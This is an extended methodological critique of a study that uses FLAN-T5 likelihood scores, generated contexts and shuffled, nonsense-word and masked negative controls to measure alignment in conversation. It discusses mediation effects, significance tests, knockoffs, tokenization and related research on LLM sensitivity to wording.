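In total, the news raises the score by 2.3 nats, which makes the reply about ten times as probable. Ratkovic's comparison uses only the first column, which gives −7.7 − (−8.0) = 0.3 nats, or a reply about 1.35 times as probable. The other 2.0 nats are in both scores, so they cancel. In the regression, they become part of the shared variation that determines the controls' coefficients, so the masked control's coefficient can reflect meaning that the context supplied.

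Ratkovic describes this ratio as an analogue of the indirect effect, but in the standard terms of mediation analysis it is a direct effect. Imai, Keele and Tingley (2010), in *A General Approach to Causal Mediation Analysis*, explain the difference with an experiment on 1,801 unemployed workers, some of whom could attend workshops on how to look for a job. The workshops might reduce depression by making people more confident about their search. Attendance is then the exposure, confidence is the mediator, and depression is the outcome. Let M(1) be the confidence that a worker would have after the workshop and M(0) the confidence that the same worker would have without it. Y(t, m) is the worker's level of depression with attendance t and confidence m. The two effects are

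indirect effect = Y(t, M(1)) − Y(t, M(0))

direct effect = Y(1, M(t)) − Y(0, M(t))

The indirect effect is how much the outcome changes when a worker's attendance stays the same but their confidence changes as if they had switched between attending and not attending. The direct effect is how much the outcome changes when attendance changes without affecting confidence. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) likewise describes the direct effect as the result of changing the exposure (here, attendance) without letting the mediator (confidence) change in response.

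In the train example, the remark is the exposure, the generated context is the mediator and the reply's score is the outcome. Ratkovic changes the remark and keeps the context, which gives

Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)) = 0.3

This is the direct effect. To get the indirect effect, he would have to keep the remark and replace the context with one written from the placeholders:

Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) = −7.7 − (−9.7) = 2.0

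*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) points out that holding the intermediate variables constant measures a direct effect, but that holding variables constant cannot isolate an indirect one. *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* (Pearl, 2014) gives the total effect in a linear model as β + αγ, where β is the direct effect, α is the exposure's effect on the mediator, and γ is the mediator's effect on the outcome. Adjusting for the mediator removes the indirect effect, αγ, and leaves β. Here β is 0.3 and αγ is 2.0.

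The toy model so far adds the contributions of the remark and the context, but the remark probably contributes less when the context already contains the news. Suppose the original remark with an uninformative context scores −7.9 instead of −9.7, and the other three cells stay the same. The remark alone now contributes 2.1 nats, slightly more than the context alone, but the difference within the first column is still 0.3. A contrast of 0.3 nats could therefore come from a remark that contributes almost nothing, or from one that contributes a great deal on its own but repeats information in the context.

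The indirect effect is also ambiguous in this second case. It is 2.0 if we change the context with the placeholders in place, but only 0.2 with the original remark in place. Pearl warns that in nonlinear systems, the size of one variable's effect depends on the level at which we hold another.

Researchers who study people can't observe all four cells. As Imai and colleagues note, nobody can see how depressed a worker would be after attending the workshop but with the confidence of someone who had stayed at home. These researchers must instead assume, among other things, that no hidden cause affects both the mediator and the outcome. With a language model, a researcher can assemble and score each combination, so filling in the missing column only takes more computation.

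The indirect effect also may not be worth knowing. Workers really have confidence, and a program could try to increase it. But nobody in the card puzzle conversations read a generated reflection on their colleague's strategic reasoning before replying. An indirect effect through such a reflection would describe how the scoring model uses Ratkovic's contexts, and might tell us little about how one speaker influenced another.

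Keeping the context fixed does make the comparison between versions more precise, because each context's effect on the score cancels. For example, if contexts shift the score with a variance of 9 and each version adds noise with a variance of 1, the difference between two versions has a variance of 2 when they share a context. With separate contexts the variance is 20, and a researcher would need ten times as many comparisons for the same precision. A fixed context also lets researchers test whether the exact wording of the remark affects the score when the model has already read a description of it. If the original still raises the score more than the control does, the wording has an effect.

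That conclusion still holds, but a small contrast doesn't show that the remark's meaning is unimportant. The comparison may also underestimate meaning more than form. Ratkovic's prompts ask for the remark's essence or its underlying reasoning, so the contexts are likely to repeat what it says but not its word order. Replacing the remark would then remove its form more completely than its meaning.

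### What each control keeps

A control's score can only reflect what is still in the text. Ratkovic's shuffled control keeps the words and the length, so its coefficient depends on how closely the score after the original text tracks the score after the same words in random order. Ratkovic names his controls after what they remove, so he calls this one the "syntactic baseline", but its coefficient does not measure the contribution of syntax.

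To see this in numbers, consider replies with the same baseline b, so that only the remark's influence varies. Let the score after the original be the sum of an effect of its words and an independent effect of their order. The score after the shuffled control is the effect of the words plus a disturbance from the scrambling. With the shuffled control as the only predictor, its coefficient is

variance due to words / (variance due to words + variance of the disturbance)

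| Variance due to words | Variance due to word order | Variance of the disturbance | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.89 |

In the second row, word order matters four times as much as the words themselves, yet the coefficient is the same as when order doesn't matter at all. The effect of order becomes part of the regression's unexplained error. The coefficient rises if the words matter more or if scrambling disturbs the score less. Scrambling should disturb the score less when the model depends less on word order.

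This changes the interpretation of the conversations. The shuffled control's coefficient increases after a shift in consensus, which Ratkovic takes as a sign of greater reliance on syntax. In the model above, the increase would mean that an utterance's words have more influence on the next utterance's score, or that their order has less. The first possibility would fit Pickering and Garrod's theory quite well, since they expect people in conversation to share words as well as grammar. But it would be evidence of alignment in vocabulary, which Ratkovic says changes very little.

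Only the nonsense-word control keeps the grammatical frame, so its coefficient should be the better guide to the influence of grammar. If speakers relied more on the grammar of the previous utterance after a shift, this coefficient should probably have risen, but it hardly changes. The results show a closer statistical relationship between the scores under the original and shuffled utterances, but they don't support the conclusion that speakers repair misunderstandings through syntax.

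Even the pattern may have nothing to do with how people talk. Take the earlier model, where the remark has no influence, and suppose that after a shift the shuffled control's noise variance falls from 10.9 to 8.3, while the nonsense-word control's stays at 12.8 and the masked control's at 4.85. With t = 9, the shuffled control's coefficient rises by 0.046, from 0.188 to 0.234, while the nonsense-word coefficient falls by 0.009 and the masked one by 0.024. The reported changes are 0.045, −0.008 and 0.006, each within one standard error of the model's value. Shorter messages after a shift could reduce the shuffled control's noise in this way.

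Ratkovic interprets the controls inconsistently. In the toy study, he explains the shuffled control's significance by what shuffling removes, treating it as evidence that grammatical coherence helps prediction. He then says that the nonsense-word control predicts the film outcomes because of what it keeps, the remark's syntactic structure, which still carries information. The second reading is right, but it doesn't support his conclusion that the film regression captures "a genuine semantic relationship". If the nonsense-word control has no meaning left, its coefficient can't measure the effect of meaning. That effect would appear in the difference between the score after the original and the score after the control, which the coefficient doesn't measure.

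### Significant in one regression but not in the other

The toy study's main result is that one control predicts the film outcomes significantly but doesn't predict the capital-city outcomes. Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern criticized this kind of comparison in 2006. Their abstract, reproduced in *The significance of significance testing* (2012), points out that a change from significant to nonsignificant is often not statistically significant itself. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) gives an example. A p-value of 0.005 looks like strong evidence and one of 0.2 like none, but the two estimates are only 2.81 and 1.28 standard errors from zero. If they come from two identical experiments, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of either estimate, so the estimates differ by only about 1.1 of those standard errors.

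The appropriate test divides the difference between two coefficients by its own standard error:

z = (first coefficient − second coefficient) / √(first standard error² + second standard error²)

This formula treats the estimates as independent. They may not be, because the two toy regressions use the same ten remarks, but the published results don't include the correlation between the estimates.

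The drop from 0.478 to 0.018 (probably in the nonsense-word control's coefficient) gives z = 0.460 / √(0.114² + 0.122²), or about 2.8, so the two coefficients probably differ. The drop from 0.369 to 0.287 gives z = 0.082 / √(0.054² + 0.068²), or about 0.9, so there is no good evidence of a change. The masked control's increase from 0.359 to 0.687 gives z = 2.0, which is borderline and would not be significant after correcting for testing three coefficients.

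A comparison between two controls in the capital-city regression is weaker than it looks. Ratkovic contrasts a control that still predicts the outcome (0.287) with one that doesn't (0.018), and concludes that only syntactic structure remains. The difference between these coefficients has a z of about 1.9 if we treat them as independent. But they come from the same regression, and when predictors are positively correlated, overestimating one coefficient usually means underestimating the other. This makes the difference more uncertain, so the true z is probably lower. The 95% confidence interval for the second coefficient runs from about −0.22 to 0.26, so its true value may not be close to zero.

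The small number of texts is another reason for caution. The 100 observations in each regression come from ten pairs, and observations from the same pair share a remark and an outcome text. Ratkovic's random effects let the average scores differ between pairs, but not the relationship between the scores. If the standard errors were 41% larger, the z of 2.8 would fall to 1.96, the usual threshold for significance. In a simple case where the control's scores vary mainly between pairs, standard errors that ignore a correlation of ρ among the ten errors within each pair are too small by a factor of about √(1 + 9ρ), so a correlation of 0.11 would be enough to lower z to 1.96.

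For the conversations, Ratkovic tests whether each coefficient changes after a shift in consensus, which avoids the usual mistake. But he then concludes that the adjustment is mainly syntactic because one change is significant and the other two aren't. The shuffled control's change exceeds the nonsense-word control's by 0.053 (z of about 2.8, again treating the estimates as independent) and the masked control's by 0.039 (z of 1.1). This is some evidence that the shuffled control's coefficient changed more than the nonsense-word control's, but not that it changed more than the masked control's.

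The most robust result of the toy study is the fall in the coefficient from 0.478 to 0.018, though it rests on just ten remarks. It may show that the grammar of a film remark is more useful for predicting other comments about films than for predicting facts about capitals. But the same fall could occur even if the remark had no influence. With t = 9 and noise variances of 0.25 for the shuffled control, 4 for the nonsense-word control and 0.1 for the masked control, the shared-baseline model gives coefficients of 0.28, 0.02 and 0.70, close to the 0.287, 0.018 and 0.687 reported for the capital cities. This would only require invented words to disturb the scores of these outcomes more than shuffling or masking does.

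## Are generated texts exchangeable with the texts they stand in for?

Ratkovic's method replaces the original remark with a shuffled, nonsense-word or masked version, and uses generated contexts in place of the passages that might have surrounded it. Two things are exchangeable if swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so that nobody could tell from the data that they had been swapped. Epidemiologists apply the idea to exposed and unexposed people. Knockoffs, the artificial variables on which Ratkovic based his controls, require it of a variable and its copy. Ratkovic's standard errors rely on it for contexts that the model writes from the same text, and a substitute can meet one of these requirements but fail another.

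### Conversations with the same hidden cause

In the influenza example, vaccinated and unvaccinated people are exchangeable if they have the same recorded characteristics and health habits. In dialogue, the units are conversations. Suppose two conversations share a topic, kind of speakers and mood (together, U) but contain different remarks. They are exchangeable given U if swapping the remarks would also have swapped the distributions of the replies. For the card puzzle, U might include which cards the group was discussing and how well its members got on.

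Suppose an analyst wants to use the shuffled remark to detect such a hidden cause. A negative control exposure has to be related to U even when the analysis holds the original exposure fixed. The shuffled remark isn't. A program makes it from the original remark and some random numbers, so anyone who has the original learns nothing more about the topic or the speakers from the scrambled version:

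shuffled remark ⊥ U | original remark

Comparability rules out a control made from the original text alone, such as a shuffled remark. In the study of food aid, orange production was useful because the weather affects oranges separately from wheat. A shuffled remark is more like the wheat figures with their digits rearranged. In the linear formula for removing bias, cZ would be 0, so the correction would require dividing 0 by 0. The masked and nonsense-word controls have the same defect because they also come from the original alone.

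If the analyst doesn't hold the original fixed, the shuffled remark will be related to both U and any real effect the original had on the reply. Most regressions hold fixed only a score or a few features of the original rather than the whole text. The shuffled control can then pick up whatever these miss, whether a hidden cause or a real effect.

Tierney, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text*, argue that if the same words always have the same meaning for the readers, nothing outside a text can confound the effects of its features, because the words determine every feature. Confounding becomes possible if readers interpret the words differently. The assumption of constant meaning is safer for a model with fixed weights than for a group of people, because the model is a single reader.

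The features inside the text still occur together, and Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) find in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* that this significantly biases simple estimates.

A model may also fill in details that the text leaves out. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) studies experiments on simulated users, whose unstated traits can change when the researcher changes the treatment in the prompt. It uses questions about stable traits, such as demographics and beliefs, as negative control outcomes because the treatment shouldn't affect them. It measures confounding by the total variation distance between the distributions of answers, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to the same event. If the questions have little to do with the traits that changed, the bias will look smaller than it is.

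Something similar could happen with altered remarks. "Gone the has train last" might suggest a speaker who is still learning English, and a model might predict a different reply to that person. The reply's score would then change for a reason that has little to do with the information in the word order.

### How knockoffs work

Knockoffs help researchers find which of many variables, such as genetic variants, add information about an outcome. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, call a variable null if it adds nothing once we know all the others. They create a knockoff for every variable. If X stands for the original variables, X̃ for their knockoffs and Y for the outcome, the knockoffs must meet two conditions:

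(X, X̃) has the same distribution after swapping any set of variables with their knockoffs

X̃ ⊥ Y | X

With three variables, for example, (X1, X̃2, X̃3, X̃1, X2, X3) must have the same distribution as (X1, X2, X3, X̃1, X̃2, X̃3). The independence condition holds if the researcher constructs the knockoffs without looking at the outcome.

Suppose that X1 is null, so it adds no information about the outcome beyond what X2 and X3 provide. Because the outcome depends on the original variables and not on the knockoffs, swapping X1 with X̃1 doesn't change the distribution of the outcome. The swap condition ensures that the distribution of the predictors doesn't change either. The predictors and outcome together therefore have the same distribution after the swap, so any method that treats originals and knockoffs alike is as likely to rank X1 below its knockoff as above it.

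W is a variable's importance minus that of its knockoff. For a null variable, W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of variables with a large negative W is therefore a cautious estimate of how many null variables have a large positive W. If 40 variables have a W of at least 2 and three have a W of −2 or less, the estimated share of false discoveries among the 40 is (1 + 3) / 40, or 10%. The extra 1 makes the estimate more conservative.

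Romano, Sesia and Candès (2018), in *Deep Knockoffs*, describe knockoffs as negative controls and explain why the swap condition is hard to meet. Randomly reordering the rows of a dataset isn't enough. This would be like replacing each remark with one from another conversation. The replacements as a group have the same distribution as the originals, but they no longer fit the preceding messages. An exact copy of the original satisfies the swap condition but is useless, because it can never be less important than the original. The aim is a knockoff that relates to everything else as the original does but resembles the original as little as possible.

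Using several controls at once requires a still stricter form of exchangeability. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests for High-Dimensional Gaussian Graphical Models via Exchangeable Sampling* (2023) points out that each of several knockoffs can be exchangeable with the original without the whole set being exchangeable. For example, two knockoffs that are identical to each other and independent of the original can each form an exchangeable pair with it, but anyone who sees all three can identify the original because the other two match. Ratkovic puts three controls into the same regression, so pairwise exchangeability wouldn't be enough.

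### Why a shuffled remark isn't a knockoff

A shuffled remark meets the independence condition, since the program never looks at the reply. It fails the swap condition. There are 120 ways to order five different words, and shuffling makes them all equally likely. The program is therefore as likely to turn "the last train has gone" into "gone the has train last" as to do the reverse. If a is the normal sentence and b the scrambled one,

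P(original = a, control = b) / P(original = b, control = a) = P(a) / P(b)

where P(a) and P(b) are the probabilities that a person would say each sentence. Exchangeability requires a ratio of 1. If the normal sentence is more probable by 15 nats, the ratio is about 3.3 million.

*Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) uses the same kind of ratio to measure the damage when a researcher builds knockoffs from an incorrect distribution. Shuffling the words of a remark would produce valid knockoffs if people used every word order equally often, but they don't, whether or not word order affects the reply.

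A valid knockoff for word order would draw from the orders that people use, in proportion to how often they use them. This could work for the sentence about the hungry cat and the scared mouse, where either animal could be chasing the other. For "the last train has gone", nearly every draw would return the original, so the knockoff would be valid but have almost no power.

It is also possible to measure the failure without knowing how probable each sentence is. Suppose a classifier labels a share p of the originals as "original", and a share q of the controls. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of text, is

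a = (p + 1 − q) / 2

so p − q = 2a − 1. The total variation distance is the largest possible difference of this kind, so it must be at least 2a − 1. A classifier that is right 99% of the time implies a distance of at least 0.98, when exchangeable texts would have a distance of 0. An ordinary reader could probably do as well on full sentences. One-word messages would lower the figure because shuffling doesn't change them. If they made up a tenth of the messages, even a perfect judge would reach only 95%, for a distance of 0.90.

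A classifier accuracy of 50% wouldn't establish exchangeability, since remarks from other conversations would also pass this test. The classifier would have to see the surrounding messages and both versions of the remark, and still be unable to tell which was the original.

### Matching everything except what was removed

Ratkovic could reply that this standard is too strict. A negative control is supposed to differ from the original in the feature being tested, just as a heated enzyme differs from an active one. It only has to match the original in other features that affect the score, such as length, number of tokens, word frequency and register (the style of language that suits a situation). This is a good reply, because the controls don't have to be knockoffs. But without the guarantee that knockoffs provide, researchers need to check that each of these features matches.

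| Feature | Shuffled | Nonsense-word | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | Same | Meant to be the same | One placeholder per word in the examples |
| Number of tokens | Nearly the same | Probably higher | May be lower or higher |
| Word frequency | Same | Invented words are almost unseen | No words left |
| Register | Disrupted | Often playful | None |

The shuffled control comes closest to being exchangeable with the original text, but only because most of these features don't depend on word order. The nonsense-word control can change even the length of a sentence. In Ratkovic's illustration, a six-word sentence about a director becomes a seven-word sentence about a tramper, although the worked example in the prompt keeps its nine words.

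Invented words also tend to contain more tokens. A tokenizer keeps common words whole and splits rare ones into fragments, so "soundtrack" may need one or two tokens, while "ziggflorp" will probably need several. The extra tokens shift the position of everything after them. If the score covers the whole passage, which Ratkovic leaves unclear, each one can also lower the score directly.

A related problem is that the masked control may differ in length from the original text. Ratkovic describes replacing every token, but "The soundtrack was mesmerizing" becomes four placeholders, one per word. If "mesmerizing" takes more than one token, the masked version is too short. It could instead be too long if the model's tokenizer doesn't treat the placeholder as a single token. Ratkovic writes the placeholder as the word "mask" in angle brackets, but the T5 models, including FLAN-T5, use their own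 numbered placeholders. Unless the code converts them, the tokenizer would treat each one as a string of ordinary characters.

Even the correct placeholders would be unusual input if they made up the whole remark. In T5's original training, each placeholder stood for a missing stretch of text, and most of the passage remained. The score may therefore reflect the unusual input as well as the absence of words.

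### Controls made by flipping coins

Epidemiologists have recently tried generating negative controls too, in a very different way. Wyss, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Undersmoothed LASSO Models for Propensity Score Weighting and Synthetic Negative Control Exposures*, wanted to know whether an analysis had properly adjusted for the characteristics in patients' records. Their method has four main steps:

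1. Fit a model that predicts each patient's probability of exposure, such as taking a drug, from the recorded characteristics.
2. Keep only the patients who were not exposed.
3. Draw many random samples of these patients and flip a weighted coin for each one to assign a fake exposure. The odds of a fake exposure are proportional to the patient's estimated odds of a real one.
4. Run the planned analysis on the fake exposure.

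A coin flip can't affect anyone's health, so its true effect is zero. If the analysis finds an effect, the adjustment for the recorded characteristics has failed.

In simulations, the bias in the fake studies was smaller than in the real ones, though the gap narrowed as the samples grew. The fake studies were better at showing which analyses were more biased. They can't detect unmeasured confounding, because the coin's weighting depends only on what is in the records.

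A shuffled remark can't detect an unmeasured confounder either, once the analysis holds the original fixed, but it otherwise has little in common with a fake exposure. Wyss and colleagues require the fake exposure to be independent of the real one among patients with the same recorded characteristics, whereas a shuffled remark contains the same words as the original. A fake exposure generated by coin flips satisfies the exclusion restriction by construction, because nobody receives it. Shuffling doesn't guarantee this, because the model reads the shuffled remark, which can therefore change the score.

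The coin-flip method could test whether message length explains one of Ratkovic's results. The shuffled control's coefficient was 0.045 higher after a shift in consensus, possibly because people write shorter messages then. An analyst could take only the messages that didn't follow a shift and label some of them as if they did, with odds based on their length. If the coefficient were also about 0.045 higher for the labeled messages, length alone could explain the result, but if it were no higher, that explanation would be much less likely.

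### Contexts as repeated draws

Ratkovic assumes that a text's contexts are independent of one another given that text. This is reasonable because each run starts from the same prompt and uses new random numbers. Five contexts for one remark are therefore exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter. Contexts for different remarks are not exchangeable, because a context for a film remark will probably be about films.

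Ratkovic also assumes that each text's summary score is independent of the others. This assumption is harder to defend in the two-sample test, where many texts share the same pool of contexts. The reanalysis of the prison study, with five contexts per answer, produced 5,170 contexts and almost six million scores. If the pool contains several vague contexts that suit almost anything, many answers will score higher together.

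The design handles much of this dependence. If a context raises every score equally, its effect cancels out when the test compares the two groups. Once we fix the contexts from one half of the answers, the answers in the other half are independent of one another, and a t-statistic calculated from them is valid.

Swapping the roles of the halves causes a difficulty because the two resulting t-statistics may be correlated. Ratkovic averages them and multiplies by √2, which gives the correct variance of 1 if they are independent. But if the two halves happen to differ between groups in the same way, each half will fit the other's contexts, and both t-statistics will rise. If the t-statistics were perfectly correlated, the variance would be 2. Averaging over 25 random splits reduces the variance by an amount that depends on the texts, so checking whether the final p-values are correct requires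 a simulation.

Pooling causes less trouble in the regression, where each remark has its own contexts. But in the card puzzle conversations, each utterance is usually the outcome text in one pair and the predictor text in the next, so neighboring pairs aren't independent.

### How generated text differs from human text

Contexts may be exchangeable with one another but still be poor substitutes for the passages people would write. Several studies have compared the grammar of human and generated text, but none tested FLAN-T5.

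Ju, Blix and Williams (2025), in *Domain Regeneration*, gave models the opening of a news or Wikipedia article, or the title of a question from the "Explain Like I'm 5" forum, and asked them to write the rest. They compared the results with the human originals on readability and four measures of sentence structure. In most cases, the average shifted, the spread narrowed and the long tail of very complex texts shrank. The spread failed to narrow only for the depth of sentence structure in the forum answers.

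Sentence lengths were fairly close, but the lengths of the full texts were not:

| Type of text | Writer | Words per sentence | Words per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | People | 24.6 | 535 |
| News | Llama-2-70B | 25.6 | 718 |
| Wikipedia | People | 24.9 | 442 |
| Wikipedia | Llama-2-70B | 23.2 | 821 |
| Forum answers | People | 18.6 | 1,047 |
| Forum answers | Llama-3.3-70B | 20.4 | 311 |

Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues compared *New York Times* writing with imitations by six models (*Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*, 2025). They classified grammatical constructions using a detailed formal theory and found systematic differences in how often people and models used them.

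Generated texts match human ones in some properties. Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2023), in *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated Text*, found that the average distance between grammatically linked words was almost identical for journalists and early LLaMA models. In sentences of 11 to 20 tokens, it was 3.17 for the journalists and 3.14 or 3.15 for the models. However, the models used more pronouns and numbers than the journalists did, and fewer nouns.

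The narrower spread is probably the most important difference for Ratkovic, who uses the generated contexts to estimate uncertainty. If a score had a standard deviation of 3 nats across real contexts but only 2 across generated ones, the method would estimate a variance of 4 instead of 9. The size of the error for FLAN-T5 is unknown, and a difference in grammar needn't change the scores much.

FLAN-T5's contexts also differ from human text in more obvious ways. In an example for the word "leopard", the gap falls between two complete sentences, where a single word doesn't fit. In another, "The thief, a leopard" slithers out of a room. In the prison study, some contexts repeat the same passage on both sides of the gap.

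### A model's own text scores higher

Ratkovic uses the same model to write and score texts, which can favor the model's own writing. The reason is mathematical. A model's average score for human text is

−(entropy of human text) − (mismatch between human text and the model)

Entropy measures how varied the text is. The mismatch (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is never negative, and it is zero for text sampled from the model itself. If human and generated text are equally varied, the generated text therefore scores higher on average. With a mismatch of 0.3 nats per token, the advantage over 20 tokens would be 6 nats, a factor of about 400 in probability. Choosing only from the 50 most probable tokens increases the advantage because it excludes the least probable choices.

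This shouldn't matter much if the score covers only the outcome text, as Ratkovic's formula states, because people wrote the outcome texts in the conversations. It would matter if the score covers the whole passage. Of the three controls, only the nonsense-word one is the model's own writing, so it could get an advantage unrelated to grammar. The contexts would cause less trouble because all four versions share them. Ratkovic suggests having one model write the contexts and another score them, which would reduce the problem.

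### Why limiting the choice of tokens breaks overlap

Ratkovic's overlap condition requires the same contexts to be possible under different events. But he limits each choice to the 50 most probable of the about 32,000 tokens in FLAN-T5's vocabulary, which gives the others a probability of exactly zero.

The list of 50 depends on the prompt and on the tokens so far. "Platform" may be on the list after a remark about a train but not after one about a film. If even one token in a context is outside the other remark's list, the model could not have generated that context from the other remark. Suppose that each token of a 100-token context has a 99% chance of being on both lists. The chance that they all are is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so the model could not have generated about 63% of such contexts from the other remark.

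Removing the limit would literally satisfy the condition, but a context with a probability of one in a trillion would still never appear in practice. The two-sample test can still work despite this problem. If both groups of texts have the same distribution and receive the same prompts, their contexts also have the same distribution, so the lack of overlap between individual texts doesn't create a false difference between the groups.

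Overlap is a deeper problem when a researcher tries to isolate one feature of a text. Tierney and colleagues point out in their study of humble language that two documents can't have the same words but differ in whether they express humility. Once we know the exact words, the probability that the feature is present is either 0 or 1. Researchers therefore compare texts using a simpler representation, which has to include the confounding features but leave out the feature being studied. A powerful language model may learn a representation that includes both.

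Tierney and colleagues tested this with real political arguments for which they knew the true effect of humility. They selected texts so that respectfulness was a confounder, and repeated this 100 times. One method used a language model to estimate each text's probability of being humble. For every outcome in every repetition, at least one estimate was exactly 0 or 1, which made the planned calculation impossible. After they limited the extreme values, the results were about as wrong as an unadjusted comparison. Weighting based on word counts almost always recovered the true effect.

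The evidence that overlap caused the failure is more mixed. In the example Tierney and colleagues report, 15% to 33% of the language model's estimates fell outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9, depending on the outcome, compared with 17% for word counts. The difference was therefore sometimes small or absent. They also suggest that the language model's representation missed the confounding features. A more capable model doesn't necessarily make texts easier to compare, and it can probably distinguish an original remark from its controls more easily.

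### What the calibration plot shows

The best evidence for Ratkovic's use of generated contexts is the plot showing that p-values are uniform when a single category is split at random. GPT-4 supplied 100 short texts for each of five categories, and FLAN-T5 generated ten contexts for each text. The plot suggests that the shared contexts, correlated t-statistics and odd wording didn't produce too many false positives on these texts.

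Random splitting explains this result because it makes the texts in the two groups exchangeable, whatever the contexts look like. Poor contexts may make the test less likely to detect a real difference, but they don't favor either group. The principle is sound, though the plot would be more convincing with longer texts written by people.

The plot doesn't test the regression or its negative controls. Nobody randomly chose which version of each remark would be the original, and the model can tell the versions apart.

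## What have other experiments found when form and meaning are varied separately?

Ratkovic's controls damage a remark to remove its meaning or grammar, so a change in the score may partly reflect how odd the damaged text looks. Other researchers change the form or meaning of a text but mostly try to keep its sentences ordinary. They measure ratings, answers and internal activity instead of the scores of replies, but their experiments indicate how strongly a model can respond to form alone. The experiments also show how hard it is to change either form or meaning without changing the other.

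### Political statements in different grammatical forms

Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, asked four models how strongly they agreed with 239 policy statements from voting advice questionnaires. The models have 4 to 14 billion parameters, which makes them roughly the size of Ratkovic's scoring model. The models rated each wording 30 times, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

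Huang and colleagues compared each statement with up to six rewrites. For an invented statement, "Cities should ban cars", these might be:

| Rewrite | Example | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | "Cars should be banned by cities" | Same |
| It-cleft | "It is cars that cities should ban" | Same |
| Wh-cleft | "What cities should ban is cars" | Same |
| Support verb | "Cities should impose a ban on cars" | Same |
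| Negation | "Cities should not ban cars" | Reversed |
| Opposite | "Cities should allow cars" | Reversed |

Another model generated the four versions that keep the meaning, and the researchers checked every one by hand. Some statements didn't suit every construction, so the researchers obtained 238 valid wh-clefts but only 122 support verb versions.

They counted a "flip" when a model changed sides after a rewrite that kept the meaning, or did not change sides after one that reversed it. Flip rates were lowest for the support verb versions, between 0% and 3.5% depending on the model, and highest for the reversing rewrites, between 14.3% and 27%. These rates leave out every pair in which the model showed no clear stance on one of the wordings. This exclusion matters most for the larger models, which were often close to neutral.

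Huang and colleagues also divided the variation in the ratings into three parts: differences between statements, differences between wordings of the same statement, and random variation between repeated answers. They define the variance due to wording as the average of

(rating of the original − rating of the rewrite)² / 2

Dividing this variance by the sum of all three gives the share that comes from wording:

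| Rewrite | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 21% | 12% | 18% | 12% |
| It-cleft | 24% | 24% | 29% | 25% |
| Wh-cleft | 24% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Support verb | 7% | 8% | 13% | 7% |

These shares are slightly too low, because the variance between statements is calculated from the average of two wordings and so still includes some of the wording effect. For the smallest Gemma model, rewording a statement without changing its meaning typically moved its rating by 0.6 to 1.2 points. The ratings of two different statements typically differed by a little over 2 points.

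Some of this effect may come from meaning rather than form. "It is cars that cities should ban" suggests that cities should ban only cars, so someone who wants to ban motorcycles too might reasonably give it a lower rating. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that small differences in meaning may remain. The support verb version doesn't change the emphasis, and its share is much smaller. It is probably the better estimate of the effect of grammar alone, although it covers only one construction and about half of the statements.

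The same calculation is hard to interpret for negations and opposites because the published formula doesn't reverse the scale for them. A model that correctly moved from 7 to 1 would appear very sensitive to wording. The flip rates don't have this problem.

Form can also affect how well a model processes meaning. Qwen3-4B failed to change sides in at most 23% of clear cases when a statement was negated, but in 48.3% when the statement was also turned into a wh-cleft. No fixed share of this effect can be attributed to grammar, because grammar matters more when there is a negation to process.

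Huang and colleagues then looked for where in the models the changes arose. They copied the internal state produced by the original statement into a run on the rewrite, at the position just before the answer. Copying the output of middle and late layers came closest to restoring the original rating. The pattern was similar for rewrites that kept the meaning and rewrites that reversed it, so one can't tell from the location of a change whether form or meaning caused it.

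### Paraphrase as a baseline

Huang and colleagues report the effect of rewording as their result, while Yang and colleagues use it as a baseline for judging other edits. For example, changing a patient's gender altered about as many answers as paraphrasing did. If a targeted edit changes a model's answers no more than a harmless rewording does, there is little reason to attribute the changes to what the edit targeted.

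The amount of rewording in a paraphrase affects how many of a model's answers change. Yang and colleagues asked a model with 8 billion parameters whether patients could manage their condition at home, and paraphrased the descriptions to different degrees. The model changed 6% of its answers when the paraphrase changed 5% of the tokens, and 14% when the paraphrase changed 60%. Comparing a small edit with a heavy paraphrase could therefore hide a real effect of the edit, and comparing a large edit with a light paraphrase could make the edit look more important than it is. To avoid this, the researchers told GPT-5.2 how many tokens each of its paraphrases had changed and let it try up to 50 times to match the number changed by the targeted edit.

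They used this baseline to revisit a study of 100 medical cases, which had found that models were sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. The four edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added uncertain phrases or added colorful language. Two models, three questions and five measures of change made 120 tests in total. Only five showed a larger effect than paraphrasing, all for colorful language in the smaller model.

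Weaker baselines would have led to different conclusions. Colorful language changed the smaller model's answers about home care 17 percentage points more often than a matched paraphrase did, and 26 points more often than adding one irrelevant sentence. For the larger model, these differences were 2 and 10 points. Yang and colleagues also compared the edits with the variation between repeated answers to an unchanged prompt. The effect of the edit exceeded this random variation in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the paraphrase baseline.

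When Yang and colleagues checked the baseline, 97.5% of the paraphrases for small edits came within half a percentage point of the intended size. For edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 22% of the paraphrases did, and the rest changed too little. The baseline was therefore too lenient for many of the style edits, which makes the null results more convincing and the five positive results less convincing.

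They also tested the procedure with a positive and a negative control. For the positive control, they swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male. The answer changed in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, far more than after a paraphrase. For the negative control, they asked the same question after making the patient one year older. In the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant excess over paraphrasing, and the fifth had a p-value of 0.046, which is not unusual among five tests.

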